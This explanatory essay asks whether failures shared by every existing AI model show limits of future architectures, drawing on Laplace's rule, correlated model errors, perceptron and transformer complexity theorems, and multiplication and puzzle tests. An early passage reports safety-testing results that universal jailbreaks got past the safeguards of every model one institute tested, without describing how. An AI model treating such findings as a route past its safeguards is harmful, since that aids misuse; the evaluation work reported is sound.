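# Inferring the limits of future AI architectures from the failures of every existing model

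## What the inference claims and how much a run of failures shows

Researchers who test AI systems sometimes find that every system they try has the same weakness, which is called a universal failure. People may then infer that the weakness belongs to the whole kind of system, and that models nobody has built yet will have it too. Critics of neural networks have reasoned this way since the 1960s, as cryptographers and software engineers do about ciphers and programs, and they are sometimes right.

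One well-documented universal failure is in models' safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, reports universal jailbreaks "in every system we tested". AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by then, on safeguards and much else. The expert time needed for a jailbreak was rising for some models.

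### Three conclusions from one finding

The weakest conclusion a reader could draw from that result is that attackers can jailbreak every existing model. A stronger one is that attackers will be able to jailbreak every possible member of a stated class, such as language models that share the design of today's models. The strongest is that they will be able to jailbreak every AI system anyone ever builds, whatever its design.

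The claim about existing models needs the least support because it covers a finite list, and the evidence omits only the models that AISI did not test. Those models may be unusual, but someone can test them.

The claim about a class covers systems that do not exist, so more testing of the same sort stops helping. The models that AISI tested are the ones that companies found worth building within a few years of each other, mostly with similar data and methods, so they are not a random sample of everything the design allows. Extending the result to the rest of the class requires a reason why the shared property leads to the weakness. The claim about all future architectures requires even more, because nobody can list the properties of designs that nobody has thought of. The reason would have to come from the task itself, or from something that any system able to do the task must have.

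A system's architecture is the design of its components and of how information flows between them, as distinct from its training data and size. Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, a stack of layers that can draw on other words in the text when processing each word. A model class is a set of systems, built and unbuilt, that share a stated property such as a design or a training method. A weakness is intrinsic to a class if every possible member must have it, and contingent if the existing members have it but some possible member would not.

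One model that overcomes a weakness is enough to show that the weakness is contingent, but showing that it is intrinsic requires an architectural argument, however many models fail. Such an argument, sometimes a theorem, goes from how a system is built to what it cannot do.

### The answer changes with the class

Any system belongs to many classes, and the evidence can support different conclusions depending on which class is used. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. An insurer estimating the chance that an aircraft will crash can count crashes among all aircraft, aircraft of the same make, or aircraft flown by the same airline, and will get a different figure each time.

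A chatbot that an attacker has jailbroken belongs to several classes of system, some much broader than others. The narrowest contains only this network, with the exact numerical settings, or weights, that training produced. The weakness is trivially intrinsic to that class, since the same trick will work on every copy. The class of transformers includes networks with every possible setting of the weights, most of which no one will ever train. The class of everything that learns by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce a network's error, also includes image classifiers and game players of quite different design. The class of anything a computer can run includes a program that no one can jailbreak because it refuses every request.

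A transformer can also refuse every request, so the claim that attackers can jailbreak every possible transformer is false as stated. The claim has to be limited to transformers that answer ordinary requests usefully. People usually leave this condition out, though much of the disagreement is about it.

An older result from image recognition shows how easily one can blame a shared failure on too wide a class of models. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, compared the mistakes of 40 image classifiers, some of them transformers and some convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. They measured overlap, the share of images misclassified by at least one model that all the models misclassified. It was typically over 80% within one category of model and above 40% among all 40 models. Many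 of the mistakes involved objects in odd surroundings, such as a wallet in a jungle, which one model took for a mushroom. Chegini and Feizi generated artificial pictures of objects in surroundings like these and used them to retrain only the last layer of each network. Accuracy on the difficult groups of images rose by about 21%. Since the designs had not changed, this part of the shared failure was contingent and came from gaps in the training photographs rather than from a weakness of image networks as such.

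*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) offers a similar diagnosis on weaker evidence. It reports that models from four families erred in the same directions when describing some 300 writing systems, and attributes this to the web text on which all four trained. The text may be the cause, but if all four are transformers, as nearly all large language models are, comparing their errors cannot separate the effect of the shared text from that of the shared design.

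### Incapacity and lack of robustness

A capability failure occurs when a model fails at a task that one working method would be enough to solve. A robustness failure occurs when an opponent makes a model fail, which takes only one input that works. Either kind of failure can occur in every model. A single success refutes the claim that models can't do a task, but a model that resists many attacks still isn't robust if one succeeds.

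AISI's tests of hacking skill show how quickly a claim that no model can do something can become false. In late 2023, AISI found, models completed apprentice-level tasks only 9% of the time. The first model to complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience came in 2025, and every model tested before it had failed them. AISI then built harder tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the institute's hardest to date, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

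A jailbreak, by contrast, proves that a particular system is not robust, and no later test can undo that. It does not prove that no system could be robust. That broader claim is about what builders cannot achieve, so a single robust system would refute it, but nobody could recognise such a system by testing alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reported that two of four leading models had held, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This result puts a lower bound on the price of an attack, but someone with more money or a better idea may still succeed. Mistaken pessimism about robustness is therefore much harder to refute than mistaken pessimism about capabilities.

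Repeated attempts make matters worse for the defender. If a system resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving 500 is less than 1%. To have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, it would have to fail no more than about once in 9,500.

Real attackers also learn from what nearly worked, so assuming that attempts are independent probably underestimates their chance of success. A team of patient experts will therefore break every system it tests if each still fails on even a small fraction of attempts. The result "every system fell" doesn't distinguish systems that fail half the time from systems that fail one time in a hundred. For a robustness failure, it is more useful to know how much effort each break took.

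### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a standard way to estimate how much a run of failures should lower the expectation that the next trial will succeed. He did so in the 18th century, when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen before. Here each model is a trial, and a model that lacks the weakness is a success. The chance of success, p, is unknown, and Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any trials.

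If each trial has probability p of success, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. High values of p make such a run very unlikely, so the run is strong evidence against them. Averaging p over all its possible values, each weighted by the probability it gives the run, yields the rule of succession: after n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). That is 1/12, or about 8%, after 10 failures and 1/32, or about 3%, after 30.

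The rule rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that p is the same for every trial, but developers work on weaknesses they know about, so later models may have better odds than earlier ones. Its starting estimate is also rather hopeful. With no trials it gives 1/2, as though one success and one failure had already been observed, and few security engineers would expect half of all new systems to be unbreakable. Finally, it assumes that the trials are independent once p is fixed, which is the least accurate of these assumptions for AI models.

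However long the run of failures, Laplace's rule also cannot support the claim that every possible member of a class must fail, because it starts by giving no weight to p being exactly zero. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next m models all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows. After 30 failures, the chance that the next 30 models all fail is 31/61, or about 51%, and the chance that the next 300 all fail is about 9%. Anyone who wants the record to count towards an intrinsic weakness has to start by giving that possibility some probability, based on something other than the record.

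### The effective number of trials

Thirty models are not thirty independent trials. Developers copy each other's designs, train on much the same text and sometimes start from the same base model. Survey statisticians know the problem well: five interviews in one household tell a pollster less than interviews with five strangers. Their correction, which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit to Kish's work of 1965, goes as follows. Let each of n results have variance v, and let any two have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of the n results then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent results has variance v/m. Set the two equal and solve for m:

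effective number of trials = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 30 models and a correlation of r = 0.8 between their results, the effective number of independent models is 30/24.2, or about 1.2. Using that number for n in Laplace's rule raises the estimated chance that the next model succeeds from about 3% to about 31%.

| Correlation r | Effective number of 30 trials | Laplace's estimate for the next model |
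|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 31% |

Low correlations account for most of the reduction in the effective number of trials. A correlation of 0.2 already reduces 30 trials to the equivalent of between four and five independent ones. Adding models does not help much, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At r = 0.8 that limit is 1.25.

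Putting the corrected number into Laplace's rule is a rough method, because Kish's formula matches the variance of averages and no theorem justifies using its result in a rule about the next trial. If all 30 models fail, r also cannot be calculated from their results, because a correlation is undefined when the results do not vary. It has to be estimated from other data, usually the pattern of mistakes that models make on ordinary test questions.

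### How far models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Errors were also correlated among 20 models that rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé and a job description.

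On the larger leaderboard, the baseline agreement between two models was about 40%. A shared base architecture added less than 8 percentage points and a shared developer less than 7, so most of the agreement was there without either. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even across companies and designs, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement connects them. A tester who counted those two as separate trials would in effect count one model twice.

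Several later studies turn such correlations into effective numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on three similar tasks and still got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes, as one would expect from the ceiling of 1/r. The count depends on how an error is defined. When Li and colleagues compared the spread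 of the models' answers with the spread of human answers, the same 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 6.5, depending on the measure.

The figure is even lower for numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 openly available models 529 questions that could only be answered roughly. The errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model were equivalent to 1.10.

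Testing models from different families helps, but only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the gain on 15 models from nine providers, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured it on 17 models that handle both images and text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, instead trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treats a claim as true, and then correlated the classifiers' errors.

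| Study | Models | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 15 in 9 families | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder test | 15 in 9 families | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 in 8 families | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 in 5 families | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Even on the most favourable row, the one for Gorbett and colleagues, a tester with 30 models who crossed families would go from about 2.6 effective trials to about 3.5. The family name is also an unreliable guide to whether any two particular models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*,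 looked for a better guide by measuring how much structure the written answers of 38 models share, based on how well a compression program shrinks two models' answers together. Pairs that shared less structure had fewer wrong answers in common on all ten benchmarks, but the association was modest, at −0.22 on average.

Different sizes of one model are no better as independent trials. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted the mathematical mistakes of Qwen models by type and found much the same mix from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), though the larger models made fewer mistakes. Someone who finds the same type of error in five sizes of one model has learned little about other designs and cannot conclude that larger models will make errors just as often.

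These correlations do not show what causes them. Shared training text, shared design, hard questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce them, and Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their own questions as possible answer-key errors. The cause does not affect the effective number, but it matters a great deal for whether a weakness is intrinsic, since a developer can change the training text and keep the architecture.

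As Chen proves, the average correlation between pairs of models also doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. If three models are each wrong on half the questions and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together on an eighth of the questions. But every pair can also be uncorrelated when all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In practice, models have failed together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. There seems to be a block of problems on which every model fails. People notice a universal failure because every model has it, so it is likely to lie in a block like that. A correlation measured on ordinary questions will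 then overstate how many independent trials the record contains.

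## What perceptrons and transformers cannot compute in one step

The best-known early architectural argument about neural networks began with the widespread failure of perceptrons, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) reports that perhaps a hundred groups experimented with them, with generally disappointing results. The machines worked well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks got harder. Making them larger or running them longer usually didn't help much. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, looked for the reason in how perceptrons are built.

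### One unit and exclusive-or

The basic part of a perceptron is a threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To compute it, a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible pair of inputs:

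- inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. θ is not negative, by the first inequality, so 2θ is at least θ and w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth. No choice of weights satisfies all four inequalities, so no amount of training will find one.

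Three units in two layers are enough to compute XOR. Both units in the first layer add the two inputs, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with a threshold of 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | First unit (at least one input is 1) | Second unit (both are 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
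| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the problem of telling whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. The same construction handles any n. The first layer has n units, and unit k outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1. The output unit weights these outputs +1, −1, +1 and so on. If m inputs are 1, the first m units output 1, and the weighted sum is 1 when m is odd and 0 when it is even.

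### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptrons in the book are more general than a single unit. A perceptron first applies a set of yes-or-no tests to a picture made of black and white points, and one threshold unit then weighs the answers. If a test may depend on the whole picture, a single test can do the entire classification, so there is no limit to prove. The blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) points out that, with enough tests, a perceptron can do any classification perfectly. Minsky and Papert therefore proved their theorems for perceptrons with restricted tests. In one family, each test may depend on at most k points, where k is the perceptron's order. In another, the points that a test depends on must lie within a fixed distance of each other. Restrictions like these are scope conditions, the assumptions that must hold for a theorem to apply.

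Only perceptrons of order 1 cannot compute exclusive-or. Adding the test "are both inputs 1?", which depends on two points, makes it easy to compute.

Parity is much harder, because on n points it requires order n, meaning that at least one test must depend on every point. Suppose no test depends on more than k points. The weighted sum is then a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are black, so averaging the sum over all rearrangements still gives a correct parity detector. The average depends only on m, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

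The book's other famous result is about connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert's proof that a perceptron cannot compute this with tests of limited diameter uses a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. If the figure is long enough, no test depends on both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum, whether or not the other is made. Each change alone has to lift the sum over the threshold, so both amounts are positive. Making both changes then lifts the sum higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the resulting figure as connected. The argument is the same as the exclusive-or proof, with the two ends of the figure as inputs.

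A perceptron still can't tell whether a figure is connected if we limit the number of points each test depends on instead of their diameter. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, it would need tests that each depend on many hundreds of points. Yet a perceptron of order 3, with at most three points per test, can tell whether a figure is convex. A figure is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Few people would have guessed that convexity was so much easier than connectedness, which is a good reason to prefer proof to intuition here.

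### The conjecture about more layers

None of these theorems covers networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert defined one family of such networks, Gamba perceptrons, in which each test may depend on every point but must itself be a threshold unit. The two-layer parity network above is an example. Minsky and Papert also knew that threshold units alone are enough to build a universal computer, so they did not believe layered networks were too weak.

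Minsky and Papert doubted that the perceptron's attractive features would survive the addition of layers. One of these features was a learning theorem, which guarantees that a simple training procedure will find correct weights if any exist. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called for research to explain or overturn it. They added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for networks with many layers. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their judgment the greatest mistake of its kind in the history of modern technology. Minsky and Papert guessed badly, but they presented their view as a guess and asked others to test it.

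They could hardly have proved it, since theorists still know very little about the limits of two layers. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) calls such limits a frontier question. It proves that a certain function of n inputs needs a two-layer network of size at least about n^2.5, but the proof had to take that function from a class far harder than anything people compute in practice. The previous record, a decade old, was below n². In August 2026, Nag's *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* proved a lower bound of nearly n³ on the number of connections, though networks of that size are not large by present standards.

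In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams answered the conjecture in practice by popularising backpropagation, a training method that others had found earlier. Units with a hard threshold are difficult to train through several layers because a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly, so it can use calculus to work out how each weight affects the network's error, going backwards from the last layer to the first. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Small networks learned exclusive-or and parity this way. Nobody had found the convergence theorem, and training could still get stuck, but it worked often enough to be useful.

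Minsky and Papert were not persuaded, and in the expanded edition of 1988 they wrote, as Quotewise records, "we stay with our research conjecture". The conjecture was now that no such procedure would work very well on large networks, except on problems of low order "in some appropriate sense". Developers have since used backpropagation to train language models with billions of weights, so on any ordinary reading the conjecture was wrong. But until someone defines the appropriate sense, anyone can defend the conjecture by saying that whatever large networks learn to do must have been of low order.

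How much the book harmed the field is disputed. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, gives the usual account, that the theorems were correct but other researchers' interpretation of them led to neural networks being almost completely abandoned for over a decade. In a 1988 essay, *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the story as a fairy tale. He cast Minsky and himself as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White so that her jealous sister, the branch of AI that builds its models from computer programs, could keep the Defense Department's research money.

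There are reasons to doubt that the book alone caused the decline in neural network research. Some researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, and the disappointing experiments that Minsky and Papert describe came before the book. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, writes that the book "supposedly extinguished" perceptron research, and notes that neural network research died again after its revival in the 1980s. This second decline suggests that the first may also have had causes other than the book's theorems.

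### Transformers that answer in one pass

Theorists have since proved similar limits for transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words of its input at once. A longer input increases the work within each layer but not the number of layers. A model that has to answer in a single pass can therefore do only a fixed number of operations one after another, however long the problem is.

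The theorems compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights, so TC⁰ is roughly what layered perceptrons can compute with a fixed number of layers. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) describes TC⁰ as a rough theoretical model for neural nets in general.

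In 2020, Michael Hahn proved one of the first limits on what transformers can compute. A transformer combines information from different words using attention. Hahn's main result is about hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. No single transformer of this kind can compute parity, or check whether two kinds of brackets are correctly nested, for every input length. To extend the result to soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, Hahn needed assumptions about smoothness. Soft attention is the kind widely used in practice, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

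*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states these conditions correctly but then asserts that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale". Hahn's theorem does not support that claim, because it keeps the network fixed while the input grows. For inputs of any given length, a large enough transformer can compute parity. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their numbers are precise enough and their internal vectors may grow with the input. The two-layer network shows that parity is one of those problems.

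William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits it uses for each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. That logarithm is only about 20 for an input of a million words.

The limit on a transformer's power depends on the precision assumed. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a fixed number of bits, a transformer can no longer spread its attention evenly over a long input, and its power drops to AC⁰. Unlimited precision can make it much more powerful, but theorists widely regard that as unrealistic. Between these extremes, *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to levels of precision far beyond practical use.

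Suppose someone rearranges five cups according to a list of moves and asks for their final order. An ordinary program can solve this by going through the list once. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), theorists widely conjecture that the problem lies outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer of fixed size and logarithmic precision can solve it in one pass for lists of every length, though a large one might manage lists of a few hundred moves.

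That "if so" is still necessary because nobody has proved that TC⁰ leaves out any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some power of n. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed this as open in August 2026, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls strong lower bounds against TC⁰ a central open problem. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes. Researchers have proved that one-pass transformers stay within TC⁰, but it is still a conjecture that this stops them from tracking the cups.

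### Writing out the steps

Language models usually do not have to answer in one pass. They can write intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought, and they generate each new word by running everything written so far through all their layers again. A model tracking the cups can write down their order after every move. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next move, so n moves need about n steps.

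The number of steps determines what a transformer can compute. The table gives the main results from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). All of them hold for logarithmic precision, and some hold for an idealised form of attention. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
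|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem solvable in one reading with a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups; nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² time |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A few steps are therefore not enough. For a list of 1,000 moves, log n is about 10, and a model that writes ten lines of working is still in the same complexity class as one that writes none.

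In November 2026 Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, that raising any reasonable budget of at least n steps even slightly, say from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems that no transformer could solve within the smaller budget. The proof starts from earlier results that transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with a moderate increase in steps. Since Turing machines can provably do more with more time, transformers must gain something when the budget rises from t steps to t⁹. Le and colleagues narrow that gap by adding filler symbols to the input. They show that if a small increase in the budget gained nothing, the next small increase would gain nothing either, and so on up to t⁹, which would contradict the gain already established there.

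This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the claim about the cups. It also means that for any fixed number of steps, there are some problems the model cannot solve, though a user can often allow more steps without changing the model.

A looped transformer can also get around the limit without writing out steps, by passing its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. With as many repetitions as chain of thought has steps, it can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, according to work that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews.

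### How the forecasts went beyond the theorems

No later discovery has overturned any of these theorems. A perceptron of limited order still cannot compute parity on large inputs, and a transformer of logarithmic precision that answers in one pass is still confined to TC⁰. The forecasts that failed were about systems that did not meet the theorems' conditions. People assumed that a result about one layer of restricted tests applied to neural networks in general, and they could make the same mistake about language models with a result about one pass.

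Merrill and Sabharwal made a careful version of this extrapolation. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any massively scaled-up model, "transformer or otherwise", will likely obey similar restrictions, because training at that scale requires parallel computation. This reason applies beyond transformers, and a record of failures alone could not have provided it. But a transformer can process a training text in parallel and still work through an answer one word at a time. Language models were already writing out intermediate steps in 2022, when the paper appeared.

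A second layer was an obvious remedy for the perceptron's limits in 1969, but training one became common practice only after 1986. The theorems about chain of thought leave a similar gap between what a model can compute and what it can be trained to do. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their positive results show what some setting of the weights can compute, and do not imply that training will find it. Their limits apply however a model is trained. Someone using such a theorem to forecast therefore still has to judge whether developers can drop one of its conditions, and how long they will need to work out how to train the resulting system.

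## Tests that every language model failed

The limits of perceptrons and one-pass transformers have been proved. Most recent claims about what language models can't do began instead with a test that every model failed. Several of those tests are now old enough that we can see whether the claims held up.

### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models multiplication problems to solve unaided. GPT-4, the best of them, got 59% of the problems right when both numbers had three digits. With four-digit numbers, it got only 4% right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*.

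Dziri and colleagues then checked whether the models just needed more practice. They trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a size it hadn't practised. Training on worked solutions didn't help with larger problems, and neither did training for far longer than usual, at a cost of $50,000. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working, which suggests that the model was partly remembering answers.

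Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers could be inherently limited on tasks with many dependent steps. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote that this and some theoretical work suggested "a hard limit to their abilities". But the models failed to multiply because training had not found weights that multiply, not because of the transformer design. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a large enough transformer can multiply numbers of any given length in one pass, and Dziri and colleagues themselves note that transformers can express every task they tested.

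A small change to a transformer can greatly improve its arithmetic. In an experiment described in Quanta Magazine, Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland gave a transformer extra information about the position of each digit. After training on 20-digit numbers, it could add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information. Addition is easier than multiplication, but the unmodified transformer failed in the same way, on problems larger than those in its training.

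In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) describes a simpler remedy. Three years earlier, ChatGPT would guess the seventh digit of 23/145, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Current systems pass the calculation to a program that can do arithmetic. That solves the user's problem, but the system is no longer a network that does all its own calculating, so its score doesn't show how well the network multiplies alone.

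### Puzzles with long solutions

By 2025 developers were training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of these models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing it on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

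Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took the results to suggest "an inherent compute scaling limit" in reasoning models.

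Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were badly designed. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models got zero for not solving it. Some Tower of Hanoi answers were also too long to fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 13 disks need about 82,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

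Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and all towers of more than 12 disks. The collapse remained, because it had begun on much smaller puzzles. Models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The full answer for a tower of eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and models typically went wrong around move 40 of 255. The length limit cannot explain a mistake that early, and Lawsen's suggestion that models stop long answers before reaching the limit doesn't explain it well either.

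The main finding stands for the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, but it is weak evidence of an inherent limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few may have appeared in the training data. If so, the weakness depends on the training data, and developers could add more examples.

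Whether Lawsen's short programs count as a recovery depends on whether the model class includes systems with tools. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, which makes sense for studying what a network can do alone. But a forecast about AI systems has to allow for the tools developers can add.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has given a general argument for why language models should fail on long tasks. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and later tokens never correct it. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls toward zero as n grows, though more slowly when e is smaller. For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, about one answer in 23,000 is correct.

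The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If errors cluster, more answers contain none. In the extreme case, a model could have a 1% error rate per token with all the errors in one answer out of every hundred, and the other 99 would be correct.

Correction matters even more. Let c be the probability that a step puts faulty work right again, and let sₙ be the probability that the work is correct after n steps. It can be correct because it already was and no new error occurred, or because the latest step repaired it:

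sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

Instead of falling to zero, sₙ settles at c/(c + e).

| Chance c that a step repairs an error | Chance of being correct after 1,000 steps, with e = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

Dziri and colleagues prove a bound with the same limit. They expect c to be much smaller than e because they assume a model recovers only by luck, when a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to the right answer. A model that rereads its work and redoes faulty steps has a much better chance of recovering. Their bounds also apply to anything that carries out steps with some chance of error, including a person working by hand, so they aren't evidence of a flaw specific to transformers.

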